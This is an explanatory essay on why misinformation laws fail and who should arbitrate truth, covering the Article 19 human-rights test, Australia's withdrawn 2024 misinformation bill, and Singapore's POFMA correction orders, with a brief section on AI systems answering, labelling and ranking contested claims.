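# Why misinformation laws fail, and whose standard of truth AI should apply

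## What a misinformation law is, and how one can fail

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it knows that it is false. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive or, in some laws, by fake or automated accounts. A misinformation law imposes duties or penalties that depend on someone judging that a statement is false. Making that judgment is truth-arbitration, which means deciding whether a disputed claim is true when the decision affects what others see or are told. Two neighbours arguing online about a vaccine are not engaged in truth-arbitration, but a minister who orders a website to delete one neighbour's post is, and so is a company that deletes the post unprompted.

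People use the word "misinformation" in different ways. *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression* (Khan, 2021), a report by the UN's Special Rapporteur (an independent expert) on free expression, uses it only for falsehoods that people spread unknowingly, as do many academics.

The number of countries with misinformation laws has grown quickly. Chesterman (2025), in *Lawful but Awful*, surveyed the 193 member states of the United Nations and found that 37 had laws against false information online in 2016 and 102 had them in 2023. Bradshaw, Lim and Haque (2025), in *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws*, counted 80 countries that passed or amended such laws between 2010 and 2022. The counts differ at least partly because Chesterman covers 1995 to 2023 and also discusses "mal-information", which can be true but is meant to hurt someone. Both counts show that governments can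 pass these laws, so a claim that the laws fail must mean that they fail in some other way.

Read literally, the definition also covers much older law. Courts have long decided whether a statement was false in cases of defamation, consumer protection and fraud. *Misinformation with Legal Consequences (MisLC)* (2024) lists Canadian examples, including a 2018 ban on false statements about candidates made during an election period to affect the result. Khan has little objection to laws like these, which tie the falsehood to a particular harm. She objects to criminal laws against loosely defined false information on matters of public interest, and most of the argument since 2016 has been about those.

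### The four parts

A misinformation law has to define what counts as false, what harm is required, who decides, and what the consequences are. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation's *Most “Fake News” Legislation Risks Doing More Harm Than Good* (2024) examined 32 laws and bills from 31 countries, dating from 2020 to 2023, and its figures show how often drafters left one of these undefined.

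Only 7 of the 32 explicitly defined false news. Even a definition may not help much. Khan cites Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods, under which a statement is false if, among other things, "it is false or misleading, whether wholly or in part". False news is hard to define because parody, opinion and half-knowledge are not always clearly true or untrue. In 2019 Singapore's Media Literacy Council listed satire as an example of fake news in a public education campaign, and had to issue a correction.

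The harm threshold is the degree and likelihood of harm that a false statement must reach before the law applies to it. Some laws have none. *The perils of legally defining disinformation* (Ó Fathaigh, Helberger and Appelman, 2021) quotes Lithuania's statute, which prohibits disinformation and defines it as "intentionally disseminated false information". Greece set a low threshold, requiring only that the news be "capable of causing concern or fear among citizens". Azerbaijan's threshold is higher on paper, since the text refers to human life, serious property damage and public safety. But it also includes a catch-all for other "socially dangerous consequences" and leaves oversight to the Prosecutor General, and as with any threshold, its effect depends on who applies it.

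Fourteen of the 32 texts named the government or a body within it as the authority that decides what counts as misinformation. The other 18 were vague or named no one, and the Center for News, Technology & Innovation infers that the power falls to the government by default. That inference may be too hasty, because a court would ordinarily decide where a criminal offence names no special authority, and some courts are independent.

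Twenty-seven of the texts set criminal penalties, and 20 of those included prison, from less than a month in Lesotho to as much as 20 years in Zimbabwe. Bradshaw and colleagues found the same leaning toward punishment in their larger collection, where 132 of the 186 provisions they sorted by type were jail terms or fines. These laws also affect people who are never prosecuted. A platform that fears a fine may delete lawful or true posts (over-removal), and people may keep quiet about lawful matters for fear of punishment (a chilling effect).

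Different settings of the four parts give five main types of law:

- Criminal false-news offences: a court fines or jails the speaker, as under Botswana's COVID-19 rules, which allowed up to five years.
- Official correction orders: a minister or agency orders a correction or a takedown, as in Singapore.
- Government fact-check units: a state office marks claims as false and platforms are expected to act on it, as in rules that India issued in 2023.
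- Enforceable platform codes: companies write rules against misinformation and a regulator can fine those that break them, as in Australia's 2024 bill.
- Damages claims: a person whom a falsehood has harmed sues the publisher for money, as in South Korea.

Systems regulation sets rules for a platform's design, risk assessment and reporting, instead of deciding which statements are false. A regulator might ask whether a company had studied how its recommendation software spreads election rumours, and what it did about the results, without ruling on any particular rumour. The European Union's Digital Services Act is the best-known example.

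The Philippine House of Representatives has passed a Digital Media Anti-False Information Act, which was awaiting Senate approval in September 2026. The bill combines rules on political advertising and recommender systems with penalties for individuals who knowingly spread false information. In Inter Press Service's *Responding to Disinformation Can’t Mean Giving the Government a Mandate* (2026), the civil liberties lawyer Josalee Deinla says the rules make sense but opposes the penalties. The two parts of a law like this have to be evaluated separately.

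### The human-rights test

The usual legal standard for judging a misinformation law is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on those rights. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and pass on information and ideas of all kinds. Its third paragraph lets a state restrict that freedom only under certain conditions. *General comment No. 34* (2011) sets out those conditions and is the authoritative reading of the article by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty.

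The first requirement is legality. The restriction must be in a public law that is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it and that does not give officials "unfettered discretion". The second is a legitimate aim, which must be one of those listed in the treaty: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. The third is necessity, which includes proportionality. The state must use the least intrusive tool that would work and show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". The government bears the burden of proof on all three requirements.

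Truth is not on the list of aims, so Khan concludes that prohibiting false information is "not in itself a legitimate aim". The committee had already written that the treaty allows no general ban on expressing erroneous opinions. A government defending a restriction must therefore show what the false statement would do, to whom, and how soon, in addition to proving it false.

Suppose a law makes it an offence to knowingly publish a wrong polling date in the two weeks before a vote. The rule is clear, applies only briefly, and protects the right to vote from a falsehood that directly harms it. Khan accepts that election laws may forbid such falsehoods if the laws are narrow and limited in time. Now suppose another law punishes "false news that causes public concern". Nobody can tell in advance what it covers, and preventing concern is not one of the permitted aims. Khan judges that many of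 the recent laws are more like the second example and fail the test. She also considers criminal penalties disproportionate in all but the most egregious cases.

States may still act against disinformation. The United Nations Secretary-General reported in 2022 that they have a duty to act when it threatens human rights, for instance when false claims about vaccines lead to deaths. The committee cannot strike down a national law, so in practice the test has effect where domestic or regional courts apply it or something close to it.

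### Four meanings of failure

People who say that misinformation laws fail may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A bill may never become law. Australia's government withdrew its bill in November 2024, before the Senate had voted on it.

A court may strike the law down. Khan lists courts in Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe that found false-news offences unconstitutional. Some of these offences dated from colonial rule. Legislatures sometimes repeal the law themselves. Bradshaw and colleagues record two repeals, in Bolivia and Malaysia, though a repeal may reflect a change of government more than a flaw in the law.

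The authorities may use the law against their critics. Of the 363 reporters in jail around the world in 2022, 39 were there under "fake news" or disinformation laws, according to Committee to Protect Journalists figures cited by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation. The Center for International Media Assistance's *Fighting Fake News* describes a woman in Russia who received a six-year sentence in February 2023 for spreading "false" information about the Russian military. Whether this counts as failure depends on what the lawmakers wanted, because a law meant to silence reporters would be achieving its purpose.

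A law may also stay in force without reducing harm, which is the hardest of the four kinds of failure to establish. The best-known attempt to do so covers 11 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, where the number of laws against false information rose from 17 to 31 between 2016 and 2020. *Punitive laws are failing to curb misinformation in Africa*, published in The Conversation, describes a comparison of these laws with 1,200 claims that African fact-checkers had found false. A third of the laws required no evidence of harm or risk of harm. A separate tracking project found just 12 enforcement actions across the 11 countries in three months, and only a quarter of them had an "objectively legitimate aim". Most of the people punished were opposition politicians or journalists, and none were government officials or ruling-party politicians.

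Those figures show that enforcement was rare and one-sided. They don't show how much misinformation there would have been without the laws, and a law that deterred people would also produce few prosecutions. The researchers thought it plausible that a few cases in Uganda and South Africa had reduced harm directly. Chesterman's survey was much larger, but he studied what the laws provide and left their effects to later work.

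### Three kinds of contested fact

A contested fact is a factual claim on which political camps disagree, whether or not the evidence settles it. Treating all such claims alike causes much confusion, because a judge of truth can go wrong in different ways.

Some claims remain politically polarised even though the evidence has settled them. For example, millions of Americans believed that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election, though Khan calls the fraud allegations baseless. A careful official could judge that claim correctly and still not persuade the people who believed it.

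Experts disagree about other claims. In *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024*, a briefing for Australia's parliament, Fraser and Murphy (2024) note that experts disagreed about public-health measures from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that official advice changed and sometimes reversed. An official who enforced the prevailing view one month might have suppressed a view that turned out to be better the next. Experts may also settle a disputed claim within a few years.

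Other claims mix fact with value judgements. "Closing the schools did more harm than good" depends partly on infection rates and test scores, which researchers can measure, and partly on how much lost schooling one would accept to prevent a death, which they cannot. An arbiter who ruled the whole sentence false would be presenting a moral choice as a finding. To avoid this, the arbiter has to notice that the claim has two parts and check only the figures.

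### Legitimacy, and where AI comes in

An arbiter needs legitimacy as well as accuracy, because any arbiter will sometimes be wrong and will often be disbelieved when right. An arbiter is legitimate when people have reason to accept its verdicts even if they disagree with them. This depends on who decides, how they decide, and with what results. A minister is a poor choice to rule on claims about the minister's own department, however fair the procedure. A legitimate procedure has published rules, gives reasons for its decisions and offers a real chance to appeal. The results include both the error rate and where the errors fall. The African enforcement record, for example, would look bad even if every statement punished had been false.

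Private companies face the same questions. Khan complained of a handful of firms "accountable to no democratic process" when she presented her final report in June 2026, according to BSS's *Freedom of expression 'shrinking dangerously'* (2026). That October, protesters in Brazil accused Meta of restricting President Lula and his supporters before an election, and Instagram, which Meta owns, shut down the account of the organisers of the US "No Kings" rallies. Meta denied interfering in the Brazilian election and spoke of technical incidents. Inforrm's *Global Freedom of Expression, Columbia University* (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board called them "recurring enforcement failures". Someone who loses an account a week before a vote cannot easily tell an honest malfunction from a political decision, so procedure matters a great deal.

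AI systems now judge truth in three roles. They answer questions, such as whether an election was stolen. They label claims by attaching a warning or correction to a post that stays up, so readers see both. And they rank or remove posts, which determines how many people, if any, see a claim. A chatbot's answer doesn't stop anyone from speaking, though one model may give much the same answer to millions of people. Removal and demotion restrict other people's speech, and demotion is harder to contest because the author may never learn of it. When Khan reviewed the large platforms in 2021, users could appeal some removals but apparently not labels or demotions.

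## Australia's misinformation bill and why it was withdrawn

Australia's 2024 bill never reached a vote in the Senate, so it has no record of suppressing true posts or stopping dangerous rumours. It is a useful case because its drafters tried to avoid creating an official judge of truth by leaving platforms to judge ordinary posts. Opponents on both the right and the left still complained about who would decide what was true.

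### From a voluntary code to a bill

The bill grew out of an inquiry into competition. In December 2017 Scott Morrison, then Treasurer in the conservative Liberal-National Coalition government, directed Australia's competition regulator to study digital platforms. Its final report in 2019 focused on Google and Facebook, and found among other things that their algorithms encouraged the spread of false information. According to *Chapter 1* (2024) of the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report on the bill, the competition regulator recommended an industry code for handling complaints about disinformation. It also called for an independent regulator to monitor the platforms' voluntary efforts and recommend further action if they didn't work.

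In December 2019, the government asked the platforms to write a code and put the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, in charge of overseeing it. The Digital Industry Group (DIGI), the platforms' trade association, launched the code in February 2021. The eight companies that adopted it, according to ACMA, were Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter, TikTok, Redbubble, Apple and Adobe.

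DIGI's *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (2021) required little of its signatories. Each had to take some measures against the harms of misinformation and disinformation and publish a report on them every year, but could choose which of the other commitments to accept. The code also said that signatories should not be forced to remove content solely because it was allegedly false.

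ACMA's first report, in June 2021, commended the companies for taking some action and then asked for two kinds of power. The first was the power to demand information, including Australian data on whether the companies' measures worked. The second was a set of reserve powers, for use if voluntary arrangements failed, to register industry codes, enforce them, and write its own standards. ACMA explained that it couldn't tell from the companies' data whether they were complying, that some platforms had not signed the code, and that a new service might grow very large before anyone brought it in.

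The Coalition agreed, and in March 2022 its communications minister, Paul Fletcher, promised to legislate that year to give ACMA both kinds of power. The Coalition lost the election in May. Labor's communications minister, Michelle Rowland, took up the plan in January 2023 and published a draft bill that June.

The draft drew 2,418 public submissions and, by Fraser and Murphy's count, about 20,000 further comments. Many people feared censorship of political and religious speech, and the platforms doubted that they could apply the definitions. The draft also exempted government-authorised content, so the rules would not have applied to an official's false statement but might have applied to a citizen's. The Coalition, now in opposition, said the draft would "suppress legitimate free speech".

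Rowland's department spent about a year revising the bill. The version she introduced on 12 September 2024 dropped the exemption for government content, narrowed the list of harms and required that the falsehood be verifiable. On 7 November the House of Representatives amended the bill further, including by letting ACMA set up schemes for independent researchers to obtain platform data. The House passed the bill by 78 votes to 57.

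### What counted as misinformation

A post had to meet every part of a four-part definition to be misinformation under the bill:

1. It contained information that was "reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive".
2. A digital service provided it to at least one user in Australia.
3. It was "reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm".
4. No exemption applied.

For disinformation, the bill also required either grounds to suspect an intent to deceive or "inauthentic behaviour", such as a network of automated accounts posing as people.

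The first condition doesn't specify who does the verifying. The explanatory memorandum, the government's official commentary on the bill, listed matters that someone could consider, including expert opinion and fact-checkers' findings. It also acknowledged that in practice the platforms would have to identify misinformation themselves.

For the third condition, the bill recognised six kinds of harm:

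- interference with elections
- harm to public health, including to the efficacy of preventive measures
- vilification of groups or individuals with certain characteristics
- intentional physical injury to a person
- imminent damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of emergency services
- imminent harm to the economy, including to confidence in banks or financial markets.

The harm also had to have "significant and far-reaching consequences" for the community or a segment of it, or severe consequences for an individual. Of the six kinds of harm, only the last two had to be imminent. Fraser and Murphy saw the lack of this requirement for the other four as a human-rights problem, because how soon a harm would follow is part of the necessity test in Article 19(3). They also pointed out that the bill didn't define vilification, and that in some existing Australian laws the word covers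 ridicule or insult.

The fourth condition exempted parody and satire, professional news, and the reasonable dissemination of content for an academic, artistic, scientific or religious purpose. The government expected courts to read "reasonable" much as they already did in the Racial Discrimination Act, which has a similar exemption. But that act also protects statements made for any other genuine purpose in the public interest, which the bill did not. A nurse who posted a warning about a hospital would have had to claim a scientific purpose or rely on the other parts of the definition.

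The scheme also largely excluded private messages, but a message stopped being private when it went to more than 1,000 people. ACMA could have changed that number, and Fraser and Murphy noted that in principle it could have been as low as two, though Parliament could have vetoed the change.

### Codes, standards and fines

The bill would have directly required platforms to publish an assessment of the risks on their services, a plan for media literacy and their policy on misinformation. The stronger part of the scheme would have worked through codes and standards.

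First, a section of the industry would write a code and submit it to ACMA. Before registering it, ACMA had to be satisfied that the code was "reasonably appropriate and adapted" to protecting Australians from serious harm and went no further than reasonably necessary. The wording comes from constitutional law. Australia's constitution contains no general right to free speech, but the High Court has found that it implies a freedom of political communication, and a law that burdens this freedom has to pass a similar test. A company could have gone to court to argue that ACMA had registered a code in breach of these requirements.

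Registration would have made the code binding. If an existing code failed, or an industry had no body to write one, ACMA could have imposed its own standard. Either house of Parliament could have disallowed a code or a standard.

Under the bill, a company that broke a code would have faced a fine of up to 2% of its annual turnover, and one that broke a standard up to 5%, or up to a fixed sum if that was higher. For a platform with a turnover of A$1 billion, those percentages would be A$20 million and A$50 million.

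ACMA could not have ordered a platform to delete an ordinary user's post or close their account. A code or standard could not have required this either, even if the post met the definition of misinformation. A code could have required both measures only for disinformation spread through inauthentic behaviour. It could still have asked for other measures against ordinary misinformation, and platforms could still have deleted any post under their own terms of service.

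The protection for users may have had a gap. ACMA could compel people to hand over information or documents relevant to misinformation on a platform. The government said this power would apply only to people who worked for platforms or provided services to them, such as moderators and fact-checkers. But Fraser and Murphy thought the clause protected people when the information concerned content they had posted themselves, and possibly not when it concerned what they knew about someone else's post.

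### One claim, before and after the advice changed

In March 2020, Australian health authorities were advising healthy people not to wear masks in public. In July, the state of Victoria made them compulsory in Melbourne. Suppose the bill had been law that March, and an engineer with a large following had written, "Masks protect healthy people from COVID-19, and the government is wrong to tell us not to wear them."

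The post clearly contains information and reaches Australians. Whether it is "reasonably verifiable as false" depends on how the verifier handles disagreement. A careful fact-checker would have said that the evidence was thin and the question open, so the post would have failed the first condition and the bill would not have applied. A hurried one could have compared the post with official advice, found a contradiction and marked it false. Both would have consulted expert opinion, as the explanatory memorandum suggested. Open Forum's *Will misinformation rules curb freedom of speech?* makes the related point that fact-checkers rely on whichever experts happen to answer their requests.

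The hurried verifier would then have to consider harm. In March, authorities worried that the public would buy up masks that hospitals needed, so a popular post might plausibly have contributed to serious harm to public health. The same post from someone with forty followers probably would not have, since its consequences could hardly be far-reaching. No exemption clearly protects the engineer, but the same sentence in a newspaper would have been exempt as professional news.

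If the platform had decided that the post was misinformation, a registered code might have required it to label the post or stop recommending it. The code could not have required the platform to delete the post, though the platform might have chosen to do so to be safe.

By July the engineer's claim matched official policy. The post at risk of being classed as misinformation was now the opposite one, "healthy people don't need masks", which had been the government's own advice four months earlier. The definition didn't cover how platforms should treat old posts or labels when the evidence changed. Under the 2023 draft, the government's March advice would have been exempt as authorised content, but the engineer's objection to it would not have been. The 2024 bill at least removed that difference in treatment.

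The word "verifiable" would therefore have given some protection to people whose claims were correct but not yet accepted by officials. But that protection would have depended on the platform recognising that a question was unsettled while officials treated it as settled, and the platform would have made that judgement knowing it could be fined.

### Objections and the government's replies

Anne Twomey, a constitutional lawyer, raised the problem of disputed and changing expert advice in her submission on the 2023 draft. The 2024 bill added a requirement that a falsehood be "reasonably verifiable", which answered part of her objection because it should exclude claims that nobody can yet check. But the requirement did not include a way to recognise such claims, and Fraser and Murphy thought it was still unclear how a platform could determine what was false when experts or studies conflicted.

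The Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent statutory body, had asked whether "information" meant only factual content or also opinion. The government answered in the explanatory memorandum that the term included opinions, claims, commentary and invective. There is a case for including opinions, because people often put false factual claims inside them, as in "this shameful government is hiding 500 deaths". But the answer confirmed the fear that the bill would cover opinion, and several senators later quoted it against the bill.

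The commission also objected to the harm threshold, which a post could meet by being "reasonably likely" to "contribute to" harm, even if it caused none or was not the main cause. The government pointed to the requirement that the harm be serious, and to its shorter list of harms. Those limits deal with how bad a harm must be, but the commission's objection was about how closely the post had to be connected with it. The 2024 text kept the words that the commission had criticised on this point.

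The government narrowed economic harm more than any other category of harm. The 2023 draft covered economic or financial harm to Australians, the economy or a sector of it. The 2024 bill removed harm to individuals and required the danger to be imminent. The explanatory memorandum gave the example of a false warning that sets off a "digital bank run". The Victorian Bar, a barristers' association, objected that the definition still did not require anyone to lose money. The Human Rights Commission wanted the category removed. It feared that platforms would suppress criticism of a company's environmental or human-rights record because it might lower the share price.

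The Law Council of Australia, the national body for lawyers, was more concerned about who would apply the test. The 2023 draft listed factors for judging harm, including a post's author and purpose. The council said this placed "significant discretion in an executive decision-maker" without any express duty to consider freedom of expression. Two parliamentary committees that examined the 2024 bill also wanted ACMA to be required to weigh free expression before approving a code. Rowland replied that ACMA would already have to prepare a statement on each code's compatibility with human rights, and that singling out one right in the law could create legal uncertainty and invite court challenges.

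The reply was weak because, as Parliament's human-rights committee pointed out, a duty to prepare such a statement doesn't require the code to be compatible. The 2024 bill also added to the discretion that worried the council by letting the minister specify further matters to consider when judging harm, though Parliament could veto these.

The Human Rights Commission argued that ACMA could not fine a company for doing too little about misinformation without deciding which posts were misinformation. The government maintained that ACMA would examine systems and processes. That would be true of some breaches. A company that promised a complaints process and never built one would be in breach whatever its users had posted. But if ACMA thought an existing process was ineffective, the obvious evidence would be false posts that the process had missed, and someone at ACMA would have to judge that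 they were false.

The Law Council reported concerns that the fines would lead platforms to remove too much content. The government said the penalties were meant to deter systemic failures, and it wrote into the 2024 bill that no code could require the removal of ordinary misinformation. The Senate's Scrutiny of Bills Committee, which checks all bills for their effect on personal rights, thought that platforms still had reasons to remove doubtful content and no incentive to respect freedom of expression. The committee also wanted every platform to have a procedure for complaints and disputes, so that users could contest decisions. Rowland preferred to leave this to rules that ACMA could make later.

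### The inquiry and the withdrawal

The Senate sent the bill to its Environment and Communications Legislation Committee on 19 September 2024 and asked for a report by 25 November. People had until 30 September to make submissions, which *Nationals Senators Additional Comments* (2024) counts as seven business days. The committee held three days of hearings and published 105 submissions. It also received more than 8,000 contributions from individuals and another 22,000 through organised campaigns.

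Conservative senators wanted the bill permanently abandoned. In *Senator Sharma's Additional Comments*, Sharma, a Liberal, called its terms "exceptionally broad and ill-defined", expected the heavy fines to make platforms remove too much content, and opposed the return of a similar bill. The Nationals quoted a witness from the campaign group CitizenGO who thought the definitions were deliberately loose so that "unelected bureaucrats" could act on their own biases.

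The Greens, who sit to the left of Labor, called misinformation a growing danger to democracy and wanted the government to restrain the platforms, but they opposed the bill partly because they thought it relied too much on those companies. Their dissenting report objected to a scheme that would leave platforms "controlled by the likes of Elon Musk" to decide what was true. They also objected to the exemption for professional news, and accused Rupert Murdoch's media companies of a history of spreading misinformation about climate, health and elections. They noted that YouTube had once suspended Sky News Australia, while ACMA could do nothing about the same material on television. They asked for a law closer to the European Union's, with a legal duty of care on platforms.

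The independent senator David Pocock thought the bill targeted the wrong problem. In *Dissenting Report from Senator David Pocock*, he argued that recommendation algorithms reward outrage, and so amplify falsehoods as well as material that promotes eating disorders and suicide. He wanted accredited researchers to have much wider access to platform data than the November amendment allowed. He also wanted platforms to remove automated accounts that impersonate people. Witnesses from the Human Rights Law Centre and the free-market Institute of Public Affairs, who agreed on little else, both told the committee that bots have no right to free speech.

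Pocock also quoted Twomey's evidence at the final hearing. Twomey said she would like misinformation to disappear, but feared "large scale censorship of contested views" by overseas companies that Australia had little control over.

Some critics outside Parliament thought the regulator would have too little power. Reset.Tech Australia, a research and policy group, wanted ACMA to be able to bypass the industry's codes and set a standard straight away, which would have alarmed Sharma even more than the actual bill did. The group's earlier paper, *Functioning or failing*, had called the existing approach a "complete failure" and recommended that the regulator write the code itself.

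The Greens announced their opposition on 22 November. Australian Greens' *Greens call for Government to withdraw mis & disinformation Bill* (2024) states that this meant the bill could not pass the Senate. Within three days Rowland had abandoned it, and the Senate committee's final report recommended only that the government withdraw it. Opposition leader Peter Dutton called this a win for free speech, as FBC News' *'Dangerous' misinformation bill dumped from agenda* (2024) reports.

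### Illegitimate, or just outvoted?

Rowland blamed party politics, saying in her withdrawal statement that the Coalition, when in government, had committed to legislating and then "chose to place partisanship above any attempt to navigate the public interest". The committee's Labor chair made a similar complaint in the *Chair's Foreword* to the report.

A good deal of evidence supports them. The powers that Fletcher had promised in 2022 (to gather information, register codes and set standards) were the core of the bill that his colleagues opposed in 2024. The dates are also suggestive. On 12 September the Coalition's spokesman, David Coleman, said that it would "carefully review" the bill. By 27 September it had announced that it would "strongly oppose" it. That was three days before submissions closed and two weeks before the first hearing, so evidence given to the inquiry did not persuade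 the Coalition.

The reversal may be less cynical than it looks. The 2022 promise concerned ACMA's powers and came without a bill, so there was no definition of misinformation to object to. A party could consistently want a regulator with reserve powers and dislike a definition that included opinions. The Human Rights Commission and the Law Council, neither of which runs for office, had also raised Coleman's stated concerns the year before, about opinions and about platforms removing too much.

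Partisanship on the right can't explain why the Greens and Pocock opposed the bill either. They wanted more regulation of platforms and could have voted for the bill as a first step. They also had political interests, since an election was due by the following May and the inquiry was receiving tens of thousands of hostile messages. But the reasons they gave were about who would decide what was true and whether the bill addressed the real cause of the harm.

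The Senate numbers help to separate party positioning from the bill's flaws as explanations for its withdrawal. Labor held 25 of the 76 seats and needed 39 votes. With the support of the Coalition's 30 senators, the bill would have become law with every flaw in its definition intact, so its withdrawal is poor evidence that those flaws were fatal. Without the Coalition, Labor needed all 11 Greens and three more senators, who would judge the bill more or less on its merits as a way of controlling platforms. Labor lost the Coalition's votes to party positioning, and it failed to win enough of the others because of doubts about the bill's legitimacy and design.

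Some of those doubts were about the bill's wording, and a new draft could have resolved them. The government could have defined vilification, removed economic harm, required a complaints process and specified how many people a private conversation could include. It could also have told ACMA to consider free expression, as two committees had asked.

Deciding who should judge what was false was harder, because the bill's opponents distrusted different people. Sharma and the Nationals worried about the government and its regulator, ACMA, while the Greens worried about Musk. When the government moved the judgement from officials to companies, it reduced the first worry but increased the second, and the first remained because ACMA could still fine the companies. Better wording would not have solved this, but giving the decision to a body that both sides trusted more, or regulating something other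 than falsehood, might have helped.

Public demand for action doesn't settle the matter, because people can want less misinformation and still object to every candidate for the job of identifying it. ACMA (2024) found that 75% of Australians were concerned about misinformation, up from 69% in 2022, and according to Rowland's statement, 80% wanted action.

### The code that remained

After the bill was withdrawn, Australia was left with the voluntary code, whose limits were already clear. During the 2023 referendum on creating an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice to Parliament, X (formerly Twitter) closed the channels users had for reporting misinformation. X refused to reopen them or to cooperate with the investigation into a complaint, so the code's complaints committee withdrew its status as a signatory in November 2023. X, which had 2.9 million monthly users in Australia, then had no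 obligations under the code, and neither did Snapchat, which had eight million and had never signed.

The bill's codes would have applied to companies whether or not they agreed, though enforcing one against X might have been difficult. In 2024 another Australian regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, went to court to make X remove violent material. The commissioner eventually dropped the case, which had run into the problem of enforcing Australian orders on a foreign company.

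ACMA's annual assessments have been fairly consistent. In July 2023 it found that the companies' transparency reports were "not working to provide transparency". In September 2024 it called the reports inconsistent and their data patchy. Its fourth report, summarised in ACMA (2025), found that most signatories had made modest improvements and were updating their AI policies, including on labelling AI-generated content. It also found that platforms had acted on fewer pieces of content and that their support for fact-checking was stalling. The fall in content acted on is hard to interpret because it could mean less misinformation or less effort, and ACMA can't compel companies to explain it under a voluntary system.

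According to ACMA's *Online disinformation and misinformation*, the regulator can't act on complaints from the public or enforce the code. DIGI takes complaints that a signatory has breached its commitments, but complaints about individual posts go to the platform instead.

The code might also have become narrower. In 2025 DIGI opened a review that mainly asked whether the code should drop misinformation and cover only disinformation (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). ACMA had pressed for it to cover both when the industry first wrote it. The case for dropping misinformation is that companies would no longer have to police people who are honestly mistaken. Researchers at UTS opposed the change in a submission, arguing that platforms have a responsibility to act on misinformation. They pointed out that the code had become the only instrument in Australia governing either kind of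 falsehood (UTS, 2025). In November 2026 Parliament passed a broader law on harmful online content, as Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports.

ACMA delivered its fifth report on the code in the same month. The code then had seven signatories, down from nine in November 2024. Most had supplied a substantial proportion of Australian data, according to Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code*, but ACMA still found gaps in standardised measures and in how comparable the companies' figures were, and it called for more consistent reporting. ACMA had asked in 2021 for the legal power to require Australian data, but in 2026 it still relied on companies to provide it voluntarily.

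## The case for laws against harmful falsehoods

Australia's government couldn't get enough votes to pass its bill. Singapore and South Korea passed laws against false information, and both are still in force.

Defenders of such laws worry most about how fast falsehoods spread. In July 2024 a man killed three girls in Southport, England, and posts falsely describing the killer as a Muslim immigrant spread within hours. Two Singaporean security researchers blame those posts for one of Britain's most severe riots in 13 years (*How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?*, RSIS, 2024). A fact-checker who publishes a rebuttal the next day reaches few of the people who saw the rumour and can't undo a riot. A law can require a correction on the post itself. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), adds that rumours travel by word of mouth to people who never saw the original post.

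Ordinary criminal law is poorly suited to dealing with harmful falsehoods. RSIS notes that British prosecutors had trouble proving that people who spread the Southport rumours knew they were false. A law for correcting false claims, rather than punishing the people who spread them, doesn't require proof of what those people knew.

Defenders can also point out that platforms already judge what is true, whether or not a legislature acts. They remove, label and rank posts under rules they can change without asking anyone. When X closed its channels for reporting misinformation during Australia's 2023 referendum, voters had no way to overrule it. But voters can remove a government, and a court can review a minister's order.

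This last argument holds only if voters really can remove the government and the law doesn't bias elections. A minister who can attach corrections to an opponent's campaign posts has some influence over the vote that is supposed to hold the minister to account.

### How a correction works in Singapore

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) took effect in October 2019. Any minister can order a correction if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister thinks a correction is in the public interest. Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (2019) defines the public interest to include security, public health, elections and preventing "a diminution of public confidence" in the government. The POFMA Office, a government body, must carry out the minister's instruction. During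 elections, senior civil servants take over the ministers' role.

One of the first cases involved the Singapore Democratic Party (SDP), a small opposition party. In an article, it had written of "a rising proportion of Singapore PMETs getting retrenched", meaning that a growing share of professionals, managers, executives and technicians were being laid off. On 14 December 2019 the manpower minister issued three correction directions, covering the article and two Facebook posts that linked to it. The party had until 4 p.m. the next day to put a notice at the top of each. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021) reproduces the notices, which called the posts false, stated that "there is no rising trend of local PMET retrenchment", and linked to a government page.

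The SDP didn't have to delete or change anything it had written, and it could tell readers that it disagreed. According to POFMA Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a recipient who complies faces no criminal penalty. A recipient who refuses without a reasonable excuse risks a fine of up to S$20,000, a year in prison, or both. The government can also order the platform to attach the notice, as it ordered Meta and X to do in September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development and Information instructed POFMA Office*. A site that carries three such falsehoods within six months can become a "declared online location", which must display a warning and may not earn its owner money. Separately, the Act makes it a crime to spread a harmful falsehood knowingly or with reason to believe it is false, with up to five years in prison, or ten for using bots or fake accounts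 to spread it faster.

A recipient who wants to appeal must first ask the same minister to cancel the direction. The SDP asked on 3 January 2020, the minister refused three days later, and the party went to the High Court. The court can set a direction aside on only three grounds: the recipient did not communicate the statement, the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible. A recipient who disputes that a correction was in the public interest has to try ordinary judicial review instead, which examines whether a decision was lawful more than whether it was right.

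### Who has to prove what

Two High Court judges disagreed about the burden of proof. The judge in the SDP's case put it on the minister, partly because the minister usually has far more information than the person who made the statement. The judge in a case brought by The Online Citizen, an independent news site, put it on the recipient.

The Court of Appeal settled the question in October 2021. The recipient must first show a "prima facie case of reasonable suspicion" that the direction is wrong, which the court described as "not a high bar to meet". If the recipient does so, the minister must produce evidence, and the court decides on the balance of probabilities without deferring to the minister's view. According to Mothership (2021), the Chief Justice called it "untenable" that a statement should count as false merely because a minister had identified it as such.

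The first step can still be hard to pass when the government holds the evidence. The Online Citizen reported a Malaysian group's allegation, based on an anonymous prison officer's account, that staff in Changi Prison kicked prisoners' necks when the rope broke during a hanging. The site attributed the claim to the group and noted that it had asked the ministry for comment. The court held that neutral reporting made no difference, and dismissed the appeal because the site offered no evidence that the allegation was true. It is difficult to see how a small news site could have obtained evidence about a secret procedure inside a prison.

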